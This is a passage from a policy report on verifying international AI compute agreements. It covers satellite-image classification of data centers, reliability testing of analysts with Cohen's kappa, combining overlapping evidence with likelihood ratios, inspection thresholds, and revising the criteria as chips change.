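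An owner could also bring in racks of chips after one visit and remove them before the next, and both inventories would be correct. Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras and controls at the entrances if routine visits would be too infrequent to detect this. The MIRI draft also requires 14 days' notice before a transfer, so inspectors could treat any unannounced movement of AI chips as a discrepancy.

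The parties could give each finding an expiry date, with earlier dates for sites that have room for more racks. An announced delivery or a gap in the camera record would end the finding early, and the site would count as undetermined until inspectors checked it again.

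## Testing whether independent verifiers reach the same answer

Two inspectors who count the racks in the same hall should get the same number. Analysts working from satellite images have to rely more on judgment, and those from rival states may reach different conclusions. Researchers call a method reliable if separate observers get the same answer with it, and valid if the answer is right. A definition of an AI compute facility needs both properties.

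Two teams can agree and both be wrong. If both had mistaken Fairwater's condensers for cooling towers, as Epoch AI at first did, they would have agreed on a capacity about four times too high. Fairly accurate teams can also disagree. Suppose two teams each sort 100 sites into covered and uncovered, and each gets 90 right. If their mistakes fall on different sites, they will disagree about 20 sites and can find every mistake by checking those 20. If they make the same ten mistakes, they will agree about all 100 sites, and comparing their answers won't reveal any of the mistakes. To detect shared mistakes, the parties have to test the teams on sites whose contents the parties already know.

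### What studies of image analysts have found

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether independent verifiers reach the same answer about data centers, though an obscure one may exist. The Federation of American Scientists' study of Ajman and Colossus noted that the public had no baseline assessment of what satellite images can and cannot do for tracking data centers. The closest evidence comes from analysts who were looking for other things.

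The closest comparison among industrial sites is a study of brick kilns in South Asia, many of which use forced labor. *Slavery from Space* (Boyd, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) compared three readings of satellite images covering 250 square kilometers of Rajasthan, India. An expert marked 262 kilns, a group of about 120 online volunteers marked 279, and an adjudicator marked 263. All three marked the same 262. The volunteers and the adjudicator also found one kiln that the expert had missed. The volunteers' other 16 were false alarms, including the remains of old kilns, half-built kilns and roundabouts.

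This agreement is excellent, but the kilns are large ovals that look like little else, whereas a data center can look like a warehouse. The study is also weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because the adjudicator was the lead author, who read the same images. The expert's reported accuracy of 99.6 percent therefore measures agreement with another reader. The images could show where the kilns were, but not which ones used forced labor.

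Agreement can be much lower when the features are less distinctive. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied 74,128 labels of building damage after disasters. The first labels came from 187 people, nearly all of them school students. A single reviewer then checked the labels, and a committee decided on the final ones.

| Source of image | Approximate pixel size | First labels the committee changed | Labels it changed after the single review |
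|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 30 cm | 37% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 25% | 14% |
| Drone | 3 cm | Lower than for aircraft | 7% |

Professional analysts would probably do better than students, and grading damage may be harder than recognizing a row of chillers. The three sources also covered different sets of disasters, so pixel size may not explain the whole difference. Still, the committee would change about a fifth of the satellite labels after one reviewer had checked them, which is a good reason not to let a single analyst's check decide a site's category.

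Analysts seem to do slightly better if they work separately before comparing answers. Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024), in *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, asked 24 students to find small solar panels in aerial photographs. In some teams of three, each member marked the images alone, and the team kept the panels that at least two had marked. In the others, one member marked the panels and the other two reviewed them in turn. The independent teams' precision was three percentage points higher, and both kinds of team missed a similar share of panels. The six students with professional experience, which averaged 22 months, did no better than the rest.

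Two other results from the same experiment matter for a national search. Participants missed real panels more often than they marked false ones, and their precision fell by four points when the same number of panels was spread over an area about 27 times as large.

*Research on Human Factors in Image Interpreter Systems*, a US Army study of photo interpreters printed in *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 6)*, found a larger benefit from independent work. Accuracy rose to 85 percent when the researchers counted only answers that at least two of three interpreters had reached independently. They concluded that wrong answers tended to be made by only one interpreter. A majority vote removes such errors, but not errors caused by a manual or cooling model that everyone uses.

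*Geo4nonpro.org* (Hanham, Dill and colleagues, 2017) describes a website where invited experts annotated satellite images of places with known or suspected links to weapons of mass destruction. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2016) reported that an in-house team was analyzing the same sites so that the organizers could see which group did better. Such a comparison is close to what an AI agreement would need, but figures from this one are hard to find.

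### A trial for data centers

The parties could run a trial before signing an agreement and repeat it later. They might choose 200 sites, half of them AI compute facilities, with several close to the 10,000 H100-equivalent threshold. Someone both sides trust would have to count the chips at each site at about the time of the image. An owner's unchecked statement would not be enough, because the trial would then test whether the analysts agree with the owner.

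Most of the uncovered sites should be look-alikes, such as ordinary cloud data centers, bitcoin mines, cold-storage warehouses and semiconductor plants. Look-alikes have misled nuclear analysts before. *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (Pabian, 2015) describes a cotton-spinning plant in Syria that was suspected of enriching uranium. It also describes a round concrete foundation near Shiraz, Iran, that resembled an early stage of a reactor and became a 30-story hotel. The AI sites should come from several countries, because designs differ by country.

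Analysts should not be able to recognize the sites. Many would recognize Colossus, so the organizers should prefer obscure sites, remove place names, and discard answers from anyone who recognized the location. They could also add artificial images. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) explores using such images in nuclear exercises, where they could keep participants from relying on preconceptions. However, the software that generates them learns from real images of nuclear plants, so its output tends to match what people already expect a plant to look like. Artificial images of data centers would probably have the same problem.

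All teams would use the same written rules, with example images and a list of difficult cases. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting images of discarded data center hardware, used a manual of this kind and measured how much its annotators agreed. The benchmark covers equipment, but the same format would work for buildings.

The United States and China should each supply at least two teams, which would work separately and without knowing how many sites are covered. If teams from the same country agree with each other but the two countries disagree, the cause is probably training or national interest rather than an unclear image. The organizers could also show each team a few sites twice to see whether it gives the same answer both times.

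The teams would first classify each site from satellite images alone and submit their answers. They would then receive thermal images and permits, and finally the owner's declaration, submitting a new answer each time. This would show how much each kind of evidence improves the result.

Teams must be free to answer "undetermined", but a team that gave this answer every time would never be wrong, so the results should include both the share of sites a team decided and the share of those decisions that were right. A team that decides 60 of 100 sites and gets 57 right is 95 percent accurate. A team that decides 90 and gets 81 right is only 90 percent accurate, but it leaves 10 sites for inspectors instead of 40.

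For every site, analysts should record:

- the category, and the probability they give it
- the boundary they drew around the site
- each feature they relied on, where it is in the image, and how they identified it
- the range of their capacity estimate and the chips they assumed
- what further evidence would have changed their answer.

Pabian recommends the labels "suspect", "possible" and "probable", in order of increasing confidence, because readers tend to treat unlabeled conclusions as certain. Percentages would be better for a trial because the organizers can check them. Of the sites a team considers 80 percent likely to be covered, about 80 percent should turn out to be covered.

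After the trial, the teams would compare their records to find out why they disagreed or were wrong. The remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | One team counts two fenced plots as one site | Rewrite the definition |
| Misread image | One team takes generators for chillers | Sharper images, more examples in the manual |
| Different assumptions | The teams assume different chips | An agreed range of chips for such cases |
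| Shared mistake | Every team takes a bitcoin mine for an AI facility | A new test, or "undetermined" for all such sites |
| Missing evidence | The cooling equipment is indoors | No rewording will help; inspect |

The parties should test the revised definition on new sites, because reusing the old ones would show only that the new wording fits the cases it was written for. Epoch AI's check of its cooling model has the same weakness.

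### Correcting agreement for chance

Two teams that guessed at random would still agree on some sites. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the teams always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. The table shows two illustrative sets of 100 sites.

| | First set | Second set |
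|---|---|---|
| Both teams say covered | 40 | 5 |
| Both teams say uncovered | 40 | 85 |
| Only team A says covered | 10 | 5 |
| Only team B says covered | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the first set, each team calls half the sites covered. By chance, both would call 25 percent of sites covered (0.5 × 0.5) and another 25 percent uncovered. Chance agreement is therefore 50 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

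In the second set, each team calls only 10 sites covered. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 percent, because two teams that call most sites "uncovered" will usually agree whatever the sites are like. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

The teams give the same answer for a higher percentage of sites in the second set, but they do worse there on the sites that matter most to the agreement. At least one team calls 15 sites in that set covered, and the teams give the same answer on only five of these. In the first set, they give the same answer on 40 of 60 such sites.

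Kappa tends to be lower when one category is rare, even if the analysts are equally skilled, so the organizers should publish the full table of answers with it. It is also imprecise when a trial covers only a few sites. By a common approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.76 for the first set and 0.12 to 0.77 for the second, so these two trials would not establish that the second pair of teams is less reliable.

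With "undetermined" as a third answer, the parties could use a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between "covered" and "uncovered" more than one between "covered" and "undetermined". *A Quantitative Method to Test for Consistency and Correctness in Photointerpretation* (Congalton and Mead, 1983) used a related method to compare photo interpreters and test whether the differences between them were statistically significant.

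Kappa measures only how consistently the teams agree. Two teams that both called every bitcoin mine an AI facility would get a high kappa, so the organizers also have to compare each team's answers with the known contents of each facility.

### Combining evidence that overlaps

Analysts rarely rely on one feature, so they need a way to combine several. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature points to a category:

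likelihood ratio = share of covered sites with the feature / share of other sites with it

The verifier starts with the odds that a site is covered and multiplies them by the ratio. A feature with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds.

Suppose a verifier has a list of 1,000 buildings, 100 of which are large AI compute facilities. The odds that a building picked at random is one of them are 1 to 9. A large footprint appears at 80 percent of the AI facilities and 20 percent of the other buildings, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Heavy cooling and a large power supply each have the same percentages, and so the same ratio.

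These three features all follow from the size of the facility. A large factory may also have a big roof, a lot of cooling and a large power supply. In the extreme case, the same 80 AI facilities and the same 180 other buildings have all three features. The probability that one of these buildings is an AI facility is then 80 / 260, or 31 percent, the same as for the footprint alone. An analyst who treated the features as independent would multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get 64, which would raise the odds to 64 to 9, a probability of 88 percent.

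The correct way to add cooling as evidence is to compare how common it is in AI facilities and in other buildings, counting only buildings that already have a large footprint. If 72 of the 80 AI facilities in that group have heavy cooling, and 90 of the 180 other buildings do, the ratio is 90 percent / 50 percent, or 1.8, instead of 4. The probability that a building with both features is an AI facility rises to 72 / 162, or 44 percent. Calculating the building's power from its cooling equipment adds no further evidence, because the result is the same count of fans in different units.

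Evidence that does not depend on a building's size is more informative. Suppose customs records connect 40 percent of AI facilities with large shipments of AI chips, but only 2 percent of other buildings, regardless of their footprint or cooling. Such a record would then be 20 times as likely for an AI facility, and finding one would raise the probability that a building is an AI facility from 44 to 94 percent.

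The six main approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are meant to be "largely independent" in this sense. They include chip security features, sensors, whistleblowers and intelligence, while satellite images are only a supplement. But some of the approaches overlap. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on what employees will reveal, so an owner with a loyal staff might defeat both.

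The trial would supply the counts for these calculations if analysts recorded each feature separately. Without those counts, it is safer to treat footprint, cooling and power as one piece of evidence about size.

### How much doubt to accept

What a verifier should do about a site with a 44 percent probability depends on the cost of each possible error. Wrongly including a site costs its owner time and some secrecy, and uses up an inspection. Wrongly excluding one could leave a great deal of AI computing outside the rules. If the parties can put these costs on one scale, the verifier should act when the probability is higher than:

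cost of wrongly including / (cost of wrongly including + cost of wrongly excluding)

If missing a large facility is 19 times as bad as a needless inspection, the verifier should inspect a site whenever the probability that it is large exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent. An accusation needs much stronger evidence. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad as failing to make a justified one, the verifier should accuse the owner only if the probability exceeds 95 percent. At 44 percent, the verifier should therefore inspect the site but not accuse its owner.

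Technical experts can estimate the probability, but the ratio of 19 is a political choice. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would have settled some doubtful cases but also given inspectors a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

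Daley (2026) argues on the national security website War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than figures from technical experts. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive verification.

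Governments would face the same question under an AI agreement with a quota of inspections. If 30 sites were undetermined, inspectors would need more than four years to see them all at seven visits a year, and ten years at three. Better analysis could shorten the list, but governments would still have to decide how many unresolved sites they could accept. They could also leave out what they cannot verify, as the negotiators did in 1963, which might mean raising the 16-chip threshold.

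### Rules for undetermined sites

A simple rule for doubtful sites is to set an error band around each threshold and class any site whose estimate falls inside it as undetermined. Epoch AI gives a factor of 1.4 for errors in power, so if the type of chip is known, the band around the 10,000 threshold would run from about 7,100 to 14,000 H100-equivalents. The band can shrink almost to nothing once inspectors have counted the chips.

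Teams can still disagree at the edges of a band. If one team estimates 13,900 and another 14,100, the first would answer "undetermined" and the second "large". This disagreement is much easier to resolve than one between "large" and "uncovered".

The verifier would next ask the owner for clarification by a set deadline, stating what it saw, when it saw it, and what evidence would settle the matter. The owner might send a chip inventory or explain that the new cooling equipment serves a refrigerated warehouse. If the answer does not settle the site's category, inspectors would visit. The agreement could allow 14 days for the answer and another 14 for the visit. An owner who refuses both should not benefit from the remaining doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a refusal to cooperate could count as a procedural violation or as a sign of a substantive one.

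The right to visit matters as much as the ability to find suspicious sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) separates the International Atomic Energy Agency's search for undeclared nuclear facilities from its work to resolve suspicions about them. Under a basic safeguards agreement, the agency has very limited means to resolve such suspicions, so it does not report that a state with only that agreement has no undeclared facilities. States can accept an additional protocol that gives the agency more power to investigate. An AI verifier without the right to visit should likewise record a suspicious site as undetermined instead of not covered.

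One group should establish the facts and another should decide the consequences. A technical body with staff from both sides could assign the category and publish its reasons, including any dissent. Daley similarly imagines a jointly governed technical secretariat that compares records and requests access, while the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. A political commission would then decide on penalties.

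The rules also have to cover a deadlock. If the technical body splits evenly, the site should remain undetermined and the inspection should go ahead, since a party could otherwise protect its own sites by voting against every visit. But a penalty should require positive agreement, because a false accusation does much more harm than a needless visit.

### Revising the criteria as chips change

A definition that works in the first trial will become outdated as chips improve. If the agreement limited investigations to buildings above 20 megawatts, analysts would miss many facilities with newer chips, since a site as efficient as Stargate Abilene reaches 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 8 megawatts of IT power.

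To avoid renegotiating everything, the parties could put the lasting rules in the main text and the technical details in an annex. The main text would base categories on the capacity of the chips present and set out the rights to clarification and inspection. The annex would contain the chip ratings, the power level that prompts an investigation, the error bands and the analysts' manual.

The technical body could update most of the annex by itself. It would rate each new chip by a fixed method, such as measuring its 16-bit speed without sparsity, so that neither side could bargain for favorable ratings for its own products. Until the body had tested a chip, it could use the manufacturer's highest comparable figure as a provisional rating. An owner who thought this rating too high would have a reason to provide a chip for testing.

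Changing the thresholds should require the parties' consent, because it changes what they have agreed to. MIRI's memory limit, for example, brought clusters into the category that had not changed. Daley points out that more efficient algorithms also get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a training run within the limit may produce a more capable model than the negotiators expected. A technical body can report this, but governments have to decide whether to lower the limit.

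The parties could review the thresholds every year, and sooner if a new trial found too many errors. Owners would need notice of a change, perhaps 90 days, to declare newly covered sites. Verifiers should keep their original observations, such as chip counts and dated images, separate from the categories they assigned. They could then reclassify the old sites under the new rules without revisiting them all, and see which had changed category only because the definition had changed.
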